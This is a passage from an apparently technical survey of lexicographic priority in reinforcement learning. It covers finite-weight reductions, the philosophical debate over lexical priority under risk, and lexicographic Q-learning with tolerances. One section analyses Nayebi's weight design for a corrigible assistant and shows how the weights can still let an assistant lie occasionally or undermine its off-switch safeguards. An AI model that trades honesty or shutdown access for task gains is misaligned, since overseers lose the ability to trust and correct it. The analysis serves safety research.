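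In the proof, a solution that is not lexicographically optimal can always be improved by moving in one of finitely many directions, whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ. Along such a direction, the first objective that changes improves by at least 1, because all the numbers are whole. Each later objective can get worse by at most N/3. Each objective's weight is at least N times smaller than the one before, so the combined weighted loss is less than the weighted gain.

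This result applies to MDPs because a finite discounted MDP can be written as a linear program. Its variables are the visits ρ(s, a), and its constraints require the visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. The starting probabilities are the right-hand sides of these constraints, so one weight works wherever the agent starts, as long as the transition probabilities, rewards and discount rate stay the same.

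For example, suppose the agent chooses between B and C in only one run in a thousand, and all other runs are the same either way. The difference in harm shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000001, and the difference in task value from 95 to 0.095. Their ratio is still 95,000, so the weight needed to prefer B is the same as before. The simpler bound D/g can be far too high in such cases, because it may divide a large difference in J₂ from one choice by a tiny difference in J₁ from another.

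Weights that are guaranteed to work can be enormous. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) chooses such a weight for MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, using a bound that includes the factorial of a number at least as large as the number of variables. With 100 variables, that factorial is at least 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸.

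Large weights are sometimes necessary, not just the result of loose bounds. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) studies the related problem of optimising over the Pareto-optimal solutions of a linear program, with the weights as additional variables. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. In some problems of matching two groups of n members, one of these solutions maximises a weighted sum of the objectives only if the largest weight is at least (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ times the smallest. For n = 11, this minimum ratio is ten billion.

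Whole units and known limits make the weight easier to choose. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) calculates a worst-case bound for its weight and adds 1 to make the priority strict. The cinema example used the same method to make one row outweigh every possible change of column.

### Training with a finite weight

An agent that learns by trial and error rarely has such information. To calculate D/g, the designer would have to know how the policies perform, which is what the training is supposed to find out. The answer also changes with the environment:

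- If C's probability of harm falls from 0.011 to 0.0101, C becomes safer, but the weight that B needs to beat it rises from 95,000 to 950,000.
- If C's task value rises from 100 to 1,000, B needs a weight above 995,000.
- If C's extra harm comes 500 steps later than before and the discount rate is 0.99, the harm counts for only 0.0066 as much. B then needs a weight above about 14.5 million.

A weight that worked in a simulator may therefore fail after deployment, even if the new environment is less dangerous.

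Training also tends to stop before it reaches the best policy. Skalse and Abate give this as their main reason for requiring the right order. In robotics, for example, finding the best policy is usually not feasible, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Suppose an agent currently follows A, the weight is 100,000, and the training algorithm finds the mixture that follows B half the time and C the other half. The score rises from −999 to −997.5, so the algorithm adopts the mixture, even though the probability of harm rises from 0.010 to 0.0105. Further training might lead to B, but if training stops here, the agent is less safe than before.

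Skalse and Abate leave open how much one can lose by approximating a multi-objective task with a scalar reward. For strict priority, there is a simple bound on the loss in the first objective. If D is now the range of J₂ over all policies, any policy whose score is within η of the best falls short of the highest possible J₁ by at most

(D + η)/W.

If the policy fell short by more on the first objective, it would lose more than D + η in the score, and J₂ could make up at most D. This bound does not require a smallest gap, so it also holds for continuous actions. A large finite weight therefore keeps the first objective close to its best value, even when it does not enforce strict priority.

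Increasing W improves the bound only if training can keep η small. At a weight of one million, an error of one in a million in the estimated probability of harm changes the score by 1, a quarter of the difference between A and B. With a larger weight, the algorithm has to estimate harm more precisely before it can learn anything about the task.

### Nayebi's weight gaps

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to design an AI assistant that is *corrigible*, which means that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the basic model, the assistant can act, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

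1. *Deference* is +1 if the assistant waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. *Switch access* is 0 if the expected availability of the off switch stays the same, and falls as low as −1 if it changes.
3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* is 0 for an action without side effects, and falls as low as −1 for large ones.
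5. *Task value* lies between −B and B.

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but it is an ordinary scalar utility with gaps between the weights. The weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease and satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min|

These conditions follow the same reasoning as the finite-weight proof. In the second condition, a lie lowers truthfulness by 2, which reduces the weighted sum by 2α₃. The lie can raise caution by at most 1 and task value by at most 2B, which adds at most α₄ + 2Bα₅. The condition makes this loss greater than the gain. In the third condition, |c_min| serves as the smallest gap because it is in effect the smallest side effect that counts.

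If B is 1 and |c_min| is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. They can be this small because a single act of disobedience or dishonesty changes a utility by 2. But side effects have no natural smallest size. If |c_min| were 0.001, α₄ would have to exceed 2,000.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, tells the truth, preserves access to the switch and avoids side effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. As with A, B and C, this result concerns the best policy, not the whole order. With the weights above, an assistant that lies in one round out of a hundred loses only 0.44, so it scores higher than an otherwise identical assistant that never lies but does worse on the task by 0.5. Strict priority for truthfulness would rank the honest one higher.

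For an assistant that is only nearly optimal, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or causes side effects. The bound is

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε,

where the Δs are safety margins, equal to the amounts by which the three conditions hold after some rescaling. The error ε is the assistant's shortfall from the best expected utility plus four times the largest error in the learned total utility. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so an ε of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to about 11 per cent. Larger gaps between the weights increase the margins, but larger weights also magnify any errors in the learned safety utilities.

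Nayebi extends the bound to several rounds, on the condition that every margin exceeds

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

The third margin is always less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4.5α₄, because of the first condition and the order of the weights. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means a reward one step later counts for less than a tenth as much. Reinforcement learning usually uses a γ of 0.9 or more. Even with a γ below 0.1, the bound contains a factor that exceeds one billion after ten rounds, so ε would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

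Nayebi leaves the automatic choice of weight gaps to future work and suggests enlarging them as γ approaches 1. Enlarging the gaps cannot satisfy this requirement, because larger weights raise both sides of it. The design might still work over many rounds, but showing this would take a different proof.

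## Whether strict priority is worth wanting when every action carries risk

With any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain on the task can justify a small increase in risk. People who want strict priority regard this as a defect, but several moral philosophers argue that strict priority is mistaken because it gives absurd advice when the results of actions are uncertain.

Philosophers call strict priority *lexical priority*. Their standard example is the widely held view that killing one innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines that your friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, but the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. Most people would go. Strict priority for life would require you to stay at home, even if the trip could cure a billion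 headaches.

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost any two actions differ at least slightly in their probability of causing serious harm.
2. Under strict priority, any such difference settles the choice, however small it is.
3. So the lower objectives almost never affect a choice.

Premise 2 follows from the definition, and the Safety First axiom has the same effect. Premise 1 is a claim about the world. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any action has some probability of being almost any kind of action. For instance, whatever you do now might break a promise you have forgotten. This alone does not establish premise 1, because two actions with exactly the same risk would still tie under strict priority. But there is seldom any reason for two risks to be exactly equal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*,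 quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who must always minimise the risk of killing someone and so have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

The same problem arises when the higher objective is something good. Suppose that creating artistic masterpieces has priority over improving lives that are barely worth living. Huemer argues that this priority would require all charitable donations to go to art, because paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

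### Ignoring small risks

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of action, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Such a theory forbids almost everything if it rules out every action that might be of this kind, and almost nothing if it rules out only actions that are certain to be. The natural compromise is to set a limit on the probability of a violation, such as one in five million, which would allow you to drive to the pharmacy. The theory forbids any action above the limit, and below it, permissibility depends on the consequences.

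Critics ask why the limit should have one value and not another. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, suggests the limit that best serves the higher objective when people follow it as a rule, since people who attend to every remote possibility decide slowly and badly. He concedes that more capable agents may be able to consider tiny probabilities, in which case the original problem returns.

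Tarsney argues in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that, in simple cases, you should follow an absolute duty if the probability that it applies is at least 50 per cent. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. Keeping a promise ranks above every other outcome, and breaking one ranks below every other outcome. If the probability that you promised is at least 0.5, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. You should therefore paint, whatever your attitude to risk. If the probability is lower, the argument no longer applies. Tarsney admits that a 50 per cent threshold seems far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles.

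Wherever the threshold is set, a rule that ignores unlikely possibilities also ignores how bad they are. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and public safety has priority over passengers' enjoyment. Raising the limit has a 0.1 per cent chance of a safety loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 1. Keeping it has a 45 per cent chance of a loss of 2, so the expected loss is 0.9, and strict priority favours keeping it. Lee-Stronach's rule ignores any possibility less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely alternative. This removes the 0.1 per cent chance, so the official raises the limit, even though doing so has the larger expected loss of safety. She would do the same if the possible loss were a million. Barrington objects to all such rules for this reason, and adds that they treat a small risk and a much smaller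 one alike.

The verdict can also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Barrington imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray and killing civilians, and both commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not test it. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people in them. Each building has a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

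Martin Smith avoids this by ignoring a harm only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one. If you give a friend a pill from a pile of ten million, one of which is poisonous, picking the poisonous one would need no special explanation. You may therefore drive to the pharmacy but not give your friend a pill, even though the probability of death is the same. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts does not make the parts more abnormal, so Boris and Doris would get the same answer. However, in Smith's system "A or B" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If you may ignore a crash on each single drive, you may also ignore a crash somewhere in a series of drives, even one long enough to make a crash likely.

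### Acts, plans and lifetimes

Small risks add up. Suppose an agent ignores any risk of harm below 1 per cent and performs a thousand independent actions, each with a 0.1 per cent risk. It ignores the risk of every action, but the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Jackson and Smith describe two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory tells you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but never to kill an innocent person, and you are not sure that the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person is 1 per cent, and each skier independently has a 0.9 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit on its own, so you should shoot the first skier and you should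 shoot the second. But shooting both has a 1.8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which is over the limit. Huemer objects that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both.

One reply, which Tarsney adopts, is to apply the limit only to single choices. You may then shoot both skiers, and the agent with a thousand actions may perform them all. But the verdict now depends on what counts as one choice. If you could kill both skiers with a single bullet but could also shoot them separately, Tarsney still counts two choices. If the single bullet is your only option, there is one choice, and its risk of 1.8 per cent is too high. Whether you may fire the bullet therefore depends on whether you could have fired two, although the deaths and the risks are the same. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of his view.

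Applying the limit to whole plans rules out too much. Huemer considers courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is less than a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, that means less than one in 100,000. A million convictions just under this level would include about ten innocent people on average, and almost certainly at least one. The limit would therefore forbid nearly any system of criminal justice in a large country.

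A limit on total risk over a lifetime makes present choices depend on past ones. An agent with a lifetime limit of 1 per cent can perform ten actions with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, but not an eleventh, even if it is identical. To perform a thousand, it would have to keep the risk of each to about one in 100,000. Huemer applies the same reasoning to juries. One jury might need to be only 95 per cent sure of a defendant's guilt, while another needs to be 99 per cent sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. If other people's actions count too, the standard of proof rises with every trial.

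Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith by applying the limit to each potential victim, since rights belong to individuals. On this view you may shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. Most court systems also stay within the limit, because the risk to any one person is small. But risks to the same person still add up, as when a patient needs three treatments that are each just within the limit.

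Huemer also describes a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If no individual may face a risk above 10 per cent, he may destroy the city but not shoot the brother.

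### Priority between certain outcomes only

The belief that no number of headaches outweighs a life is about outcomes that are certain, so it does not imply that no number of headaches outweighs a tiny chance of death. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use this distinction to defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility.

Lee-Stronach's thesis illustrates the method by giving saving a life a value of 10. Curing more headaches is always better, but the total value of cured headaches approaches 10 without reaching it, so if the results are certain, saving a life is better than curing any number of headaches. Now suppose you can give $1,000 either to a charity that has only a 1 per cent chance of saving a life, because its mosquito nets are usually defective, or to one that will certainly cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5. The expected values are 0.1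 and 5, so you should cure the headaches.

Here we don't have to ignore any possibility, and the utility is a single real number. Like the arctangent utility for whole numbers, it keeps strict priority between outcomes but not between lotteries.

The method requires each additional headache to matter less than the one before, so some people's headaches count for less than other people's. Accumulation also causes a problem. Suppose each further donation of $1,000 does half as much good as the last. The seventh is then worth only 0.08, less than the 1 per cent chance of saving a life, so you should switch to the mosquito nets. This assumes that your earlier donations count. Otherwise, you could increase the value of a donation just by paying it in instalments. But if they count, it is hard to see why headaches cured by other people, even centuries ago, should not count as well. Lee-Stronach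 rejects both the rule that past actions always count and the rule that they never do, and looks for a principle that decides when they matter. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) agree that giving lives infinite importance is untenable under risk, but argue that bounding the value of lesser goods also creates many problems.

### When the higher objective really ties

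In some settings, premise 1 is false. Suppose a robot's first objective is to get out of a maze and its second is to do so quickly. If the maze is finite and has no traps, many policies are certain to reach the exit eventually, even if the robot sometimes slips in a random direction. These policies tie exactly on the first objective, so they are ranked by speed.

Such ties are easily broken. If the robot has a deadline, or a battery that may run out, different routes usually have different probabilities of success. Discounting also breaks ties. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit is worth 0.39 on the tenth step and 0.31 on the twelfth. The first objective then favours speed, so a lower objective such as saving energy matters only when choosing between equally fast routes.

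Ties are also more common if the higher objective concerns what an agent intends rather than what it causes. Huemer discusses the doctrine of double effect, on which it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally but sometimes permissible to harm them as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may be unsure whether civilians will die but certain that he does not intend to kill any. If most actions have no chance of being intentional harm, they tie on the higher objective, and other considerations can decide between them. One difficulty is that people may have unconscious intentions. A more serious one is that someone may intentionally harm a person who is only probably guilty, and the theory must then say what probability of innocence is acceptable.

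Some defenders of strict priority reject trade-offs on principle, even where there is no tie. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies lexical priority to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. Strict priority is most plausible in cases like these, where one option is clearly more dangerous and the benefits are minor by comparison. But a large finite weight leads to the same choice in such cases. The two approaches lead to different choices when the difference in risk is tiny or the benefit is enormous, which is where strict priority is hardest to defend.

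### Exact or tolerant priority

Where ties are rare, a designer must choose between strict priority, under which the lower objectives hardly ever matter, and a more tolerant rule that is no longer a lexicographic order. Strict priority favours policy B over the slightly riskier policy C, whose task value is twenty times as high, even if their probabilities of harm differ by only one in a billion. Anyone who would choose C in that case, if its task value were large enough, has given up strict priority. So has anyone who sets a limit on risk, bounds the value of the task, or uses a learning algorithm with thresholds or slack.

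Barrington proposes a tolerant rule, *Filtered Maximization*, which first removes the actions with too much expected violation of duty and then picks the remaining action with the highest expected value. The rule adds up the probabilities of all violations, so a risk still counts in full when it is divided into smaller parts. But because the rule limits an average, it can violate independence, as the delivery robot's limit on damage did. Anyone using the rule must also decide whether the limit applies to single actions or whole plans.

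Huemer recommends giving violations a finite weight instead. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a probability p of a violation has weight p × W. Someone who prefers C to B then values avoiding one harm at less than 95,000 units of task value. A scalar reward can express this preference, and small risks add up consistently. A thousand actions with a 0.1 per cent risk each have a total weight of W, whether one assesses them separately or together. But a large enough benefit can then justify even a violation that is sure to happen, which absolutists wanted to rule out.

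## Learning a strict priority order with one value function per objective

An agent that follows a strict priority order needs more than one number per action, so the usual method estimates a separate value for each objective. In each state, it uses the higher-priority objectives to rule out actions before considering the lower ones. In *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) trace the idea to work on *ordinal dynamic programming* by Mitten in 1974 and Sobel in 1975.

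### Why it is enough to choose well in each state

Strict priority ranks whole policies, but this method only compares actions within one state. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that this is enough in a finite lexicographic MDP where every objective is discounted. In such an MDP, a policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if, in each state, it uses only actions with the lexicographically highest vector of optimal action values.

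The proof solves a series of ever smaller MDPs:

1. Ignore every objective except the first. This leaves an ordinary MDP, in which a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always chooses an action with the highest value.
2. Delete all the other actions. In the smaller MDP that remains, every policy is optimal on the first objective.
3. Solve this smaller MDP for the second objective alone, delete the actions that are not optimal for it, and continue with the third.

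In the general lexicographic MDPs that Shakerinava and colleagues study, the return on the second objective can also depend on the return on the first. This dependence is not a problem, because every policy in the smaller MDP has the same expected return on the first objective, so one can treat that return as a fixed part of the reward.

A small map illustrates such an order. Leaving certain states on the map carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one state, the left side is safer than the right, so the best policy goes left and gives up a large reward. From another state, both sides are equally safe, so the best policy goes right to collect more reward.

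If the first objective is not discounted, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the first objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, however late, and the second gives a reward of 1 for every step spent waiting beforehand, discounted at a rate of 0.9. An agent that waits n steps and then goes to the goal gets 1 on the first objective, and its return on the second approaches 10 as n grows. Waiting forever gives 10 on the second objective, but the agent never reaches the goal. Any plan to wait a fixed number of steps is therefore worse than waiting one step more. Choosing greedily in each state fails because waiting always looks as good as going on the first objective, since the agent could still go later.

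The safety objective of Shakerinava and colleagues is also undiscounted, but it does not cause this problem if the second objective is discounted, because a policy that puts off a disaster forever has avoided it.

### Ties that appear only in the limit

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) already filtered actions by one objective after another in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a hungry ass that stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, so it guards both and starves. They suggest putting eating first, but counting food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive. Many policies then tie on eating, and the ass can choose the one that loses the fewest plates. They point out that a lower objective is useful only if the main one can be optimized in several ways.

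If the transition probabilities are known, *value iteration* can find the optimal values of an ordinary MDP. It starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best value any action achieves under the current guess. With a discount rate of 0.9, each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, because taking a maximum never magnifies an error.

A small change in two vectors can cause a large change in their lexicographic maximum. The maximum of (1, 0) and (1, 10) is (1, 10). If we raise the first entry of (1, 0) by a billionth, the maximum becomes (1.000000001, 0), and its second entry falls from 10 to 0. Gábor and colleagues note that no way of measuring distances between vectors avoids this problem, so the standard convergence proof does not carry over.

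They therefore prove convergence one objective at a time. The values for the first objective converge as usual. They then assume that after enough rounds the set of best actions on the first objective is correct, but this can fail. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 on the first objective and ends the run, while action b gives 0.1 at every step forever. At a discount rate of 0.9, both have a value of exactly 1. But if value iteration starts from zero, its estimate for b after n rounds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.99997 after 100 rounds and always less than 1. An exact comparison therefore discards b every time, even if b is much better on the second objective. Treating values as equal when they differ by less than a small tolerance solves the problem.

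### Lexicographic Q-learning

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate action values from experience. Skalse and colleagues adapt Q-learning for this purpose. The agent keeps one table of estimates Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective i and uses a small tolerance τ. At each step, it does the following:

1. Keep the actions whose Q₁ is within τ of the highest Q₁ in the current state.
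2. Among these, keep the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest Q₂ that is left, and continue through the remaining objectives.
3. Take one of the actions that survive, or occasionally a random action in order to explore. Exploration becomes rarer as training goes on.
4. Observe the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on and the next state s′, and update every table:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

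The learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. The maximum covers only the actions a′ in the next state that pass the filters for objectives 1 to i − 1. The first objective has no earlier filters, so its maximum covers every action and its table follows ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with three routes. Its first objective is to avoid harm, with a reward of −1 for an accident, and its second is to make deliveries.

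| Route | Q₁ (avoiding harm) | Q₂ (deliveries) |
|---|---|---|
| Footpath | −0.0100 | 4 |
| Cycle lane | −0.0101 | 6 |
| Road | −0.0300 | 9 |

Let τ be 0.001. The highest Q₁ is −0.0100, so the robot keeps every route with a Q₁ of at least −0.0110. This rules out the road. Of the other two routes, the robot takes the cycle lane because it has the higher Q₂.

The robot also has to update its estimates for the action that brought it to the junction. Suppose they were −0.0200 and 5, the action earned rewards of 0 and 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimates are

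Q₁ = −0.0200 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−0.0100) + 0.0200] = −0.0189

Q₂ = 5 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5] = 5.14

The update for Q₂ uses the cycle lane's 6, not the road's 9. If the maximum covered all three routes, the new Q₂ would be 5.41, and repeated updates would lead the robot to overvalue the junction because of deliveries by a road it won't use.

With a tolerance of zero, only the footpath would pass the first filter, because its Q₁ is higher by 0.0001. Choosing the footpath is right if the cycle lane really is more dangerous. But if the difference is an estimation error, the robot gives up two units of delivery value without being any safer.

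### When the method converges

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount rate is below 1, or every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. An example is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must therefore try every action in every state infinitely often.
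- The tolerance τ is greater than zero and smaller than the smallest difference |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′)| between the true values of two different actions, over all states and objectives.

Taken literally, the last condition excludes every case where the method is useful. If two actions in some state have equal values on an objective, the smallest difference is zero, and no positive τ is smaller than zero. The theorem would then apply only to problems without ties, where the first objective determines a single action in every state and the other tables never affect the policy.

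The condition must mean the smallest difference, g, between unequal values. With this correction, the first filter works as intended once every estimate in the first table is close enough to its true value. Suppose all the errors are below e.

- Two actions with equal true values have estimates that differ by less than 2e. The filter keeps both if 2e is at most τ.
- An action that is truly worse than the best by at least g has an estimate that is lower by more than g − 2e. The filter removes it if g − 2e is at least τ.

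Both hold if e is at most τ/2 and at most (g − τ)/2. Setting τ = g/2 allows the largest errors, up to g/4. For example, with the 0.001 difference in risk between policies B and C, the tolerance would be 0.0005 and the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.00025.

The rest of the proof takes the objectives in order, much like the proof for known MDPs. The first table converges because it follows ordinary Q-learning, so its errors eventually become and stay small enough for the first filter to keep exactly the right actions in every state. From then on, the second table follows ordinary Q-learning in the smaller MDP that has only those actions. Any wrong values it learned earlier fade, since Q-learning converges from any starting values. The same reasoning applies to each later table in turn.

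The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and the agent cannot tell from its estimates whether a filter has settled. The theorem also covers only values stored in tables, not neural networks.

### Why learned values need a tolerance

Even if two actions are equally safe, their estimated values will rarely be equal. Suppose each action has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the agent estimates this chance by trying each action 10,000 times and counting accidents. The probability that the two counts are equal is only about 3 per cent. More data makes the estimates more accurate but an exact tie less likely. After a million tries of each action, the probability of a tie is about 0.3 per cent. With no tolerance for small differences, chance would nearly always decide which action looks safer, and the second objective would hardly ever matter.

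Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of two actions with estimated values of 0.999 and 0.998, which may differ only because learning has not finished. A strict rule would discard the second action, although it is practically as good. He compared the strict rule with one that tolerates small differences in a simulated taxi, whose first objective was to obey traffic laws and whose second was to earn rewards by transporting passengers. After two million learning steps, the taxi using the strict rule had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points.

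Exact comparison can work when some actions never lead to a rule violation, because the value estimates for those actions have no noise. If the table of violations starts at zero, their values stay at exactly 0 however often the agent tries them. These actions tie, so the agent can use the second objective to choose among them. Exact comparison fails when every action carries some risk, because the agent then has to estimate how large each risk is.

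The tolerance is hard to choose because the designer usually does not know g. Using a single τ for all objectives is also a problem when one objective is a probability and another runs into the hundreds, although the designer can rescale the rewards or use a different tolerance for each objective. Alcaraz suggests the tolerance could be a percentage of the difference between the best and worst values in the current state. But if one action is certain to cause harm and another is perfectly safe, a 10 per cent tolerance would also admit an action with a 10 per cent chance of harm.

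For a tolerance of any size, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. In the limit, the policy falls short of the lexicographically optimal one by at most

τ/(1 − γ)

on each of the first two objectives. The division by 1 − γ is necessary because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. Suppose that in every state one action costs τ on the first objective and the other costs nothing, while the second objective favours the costly one. Each costly choice is within the tolerance, since the agent could stop after making it. The agent makes it every time, and the discounted costs add up to τ/(1 − γ).

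When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the tolerance. If the first objective is to avoid a single accident with a penalty of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the accident. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.001 would require a tolerance below 0.00001.

The guarantee does not extend to a third objective, even in a single-step problem. An action that is slightly worse than the best on the first objective may pass the first filter. If it is much better on the second objective, the second filter will remove the lexicographically best action. The chosen action can then be worse on the third objective by any amount.

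A tolerance that shrinks during training would eventually fall below g, so the designer would not need to know g. But Skalse and colleagues warn against shrinking it too fast. If the tolerance becomes smaller than the errors in the estimates, the choice between equally good actions again depends on chance. The average of n independent samples typically has an error proportional to 1/√n, so for such estimates a tolerance of n^(−1/4) would shrink slowly enough. If the rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, after a million samples the error is about 0.001 and the tolerance about 0.03. Q-learning can need an even slower schedule, because each of its estimates depends on other estimates that are still changing. Some designers also use larger tolerances to relax the priority order.

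### The cost of more objectives

Each additional objective requires another table and another filter, but not a separate training run, because each observation updates every table. Memory and computation per step therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of objectives. A lower-priority objective may still take longer to learn, because its table may not settle until the filters above it have settled. Skalse and colleagues tested how well their algorithms scale and perform, and consider them practical.

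### Goals about whole runs

The methods so far add up rewards step by step, but some goals concern an entire run. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks goals such as "keep returning to these places for ever" and "never enter a dangerous area". The agent first maximises the probability of achieving the top goal, then the probability of the next, and so on.

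In one of their examples, a robot on a grid sometimes moves two squares instead of one, with probability p. It has two goals, to avoid danger and to patrol either of two pairs of places for ever. If patrolling comes first, the robot can patrol with certainty but avoids danger with probability at most 1 − p(1 − p). If avoiding danger comes first, it can avoid danger with certainty but patrols successfully only with probability p. When p is 0.5, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of entering a dangerous area and a 50 per cent chance of failing to patrol.

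Hahn and colleagues combine all the goals into one scalar reward instead of keeping one table per goal. A small state machine for each goal records progress. Whenever the robot makes progress of the required kind, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ, and if it ends, the robot receives a reward that depends on which goals have advanced. The chance of receiving this reward exceeds the chance of achieving the goal by at most (1 − ζ) × E, where E is the largest expected number of such steps before the robot settles into its long-run pattern. If ζ is 0.99 and E is 5, the error is at most 0.05.

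These errors rule out a strict comparison, since even a tiny error on the top goal would outweigh every real difference on the lower ones. Hahn and colleagues instead use the fact that they need to consider only finitely many strategies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between the strategies' probabilities of achieving a goal. As with D/g, a large enough finite weight then gives the right optimal strategy, and any standard algorithm for scalar rewards can learn it. But someone has to choose the weights and ζ without knowing that smallest difference.

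Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, return to action filtering, with known transition probabilities. They allow the first objective to be the expected highest cost of any single step on the way to a destination, while the second is the expected total cost. The state has to include the highest cost so far, because a later step adds to the first objective only if it exceeds that cost. Once a robot has taken a step that costs 30, later steps costing up to 30 add nothing to the first objective. Many actions then tie on that objective, and the total cost can decide between them.

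In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to pass through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30, while every other square costs 20. The algorithm sends it through the gateway with the lower cost. After incurring the cost of 30, however, the robot could wander forever without raising its worst cost, like the agent that keeps waiting instead of going to its goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the run to 200 steps and adding a penalty of a million for not arriving. Arriving therefore has a large but finite weight, not strict priority, and a reduction of 70 in the expected worst cost could still justify raising the chance of failure by about 0.00007.

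## Thresholds and slack: relaxing the order and what it breaks

An agent with a strict priority order needs a small tolerance just to recognise ties between estimated values. Designers often want a looser order, in which the agent gives up some of a higher objective whenever this helps a lower one, up to a limit. A *threshold* sets the limit at a fixed level of the higher objective, above which the agent ignores further improvement in it. *Slack* sets the limit at a fixed distance below the best achievable value.

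Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate thresholds and slack with a journey. A traveller with a threshold needs to arrive within 30 minutes. A traveller with slack accepts a journey up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the threshold allows 30 minutes and the slack allows 24. If roadworks raise the fastest time to 40 minutes, no route meets the threshold, but the slack allows 48 minutes.

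### Comparing policies

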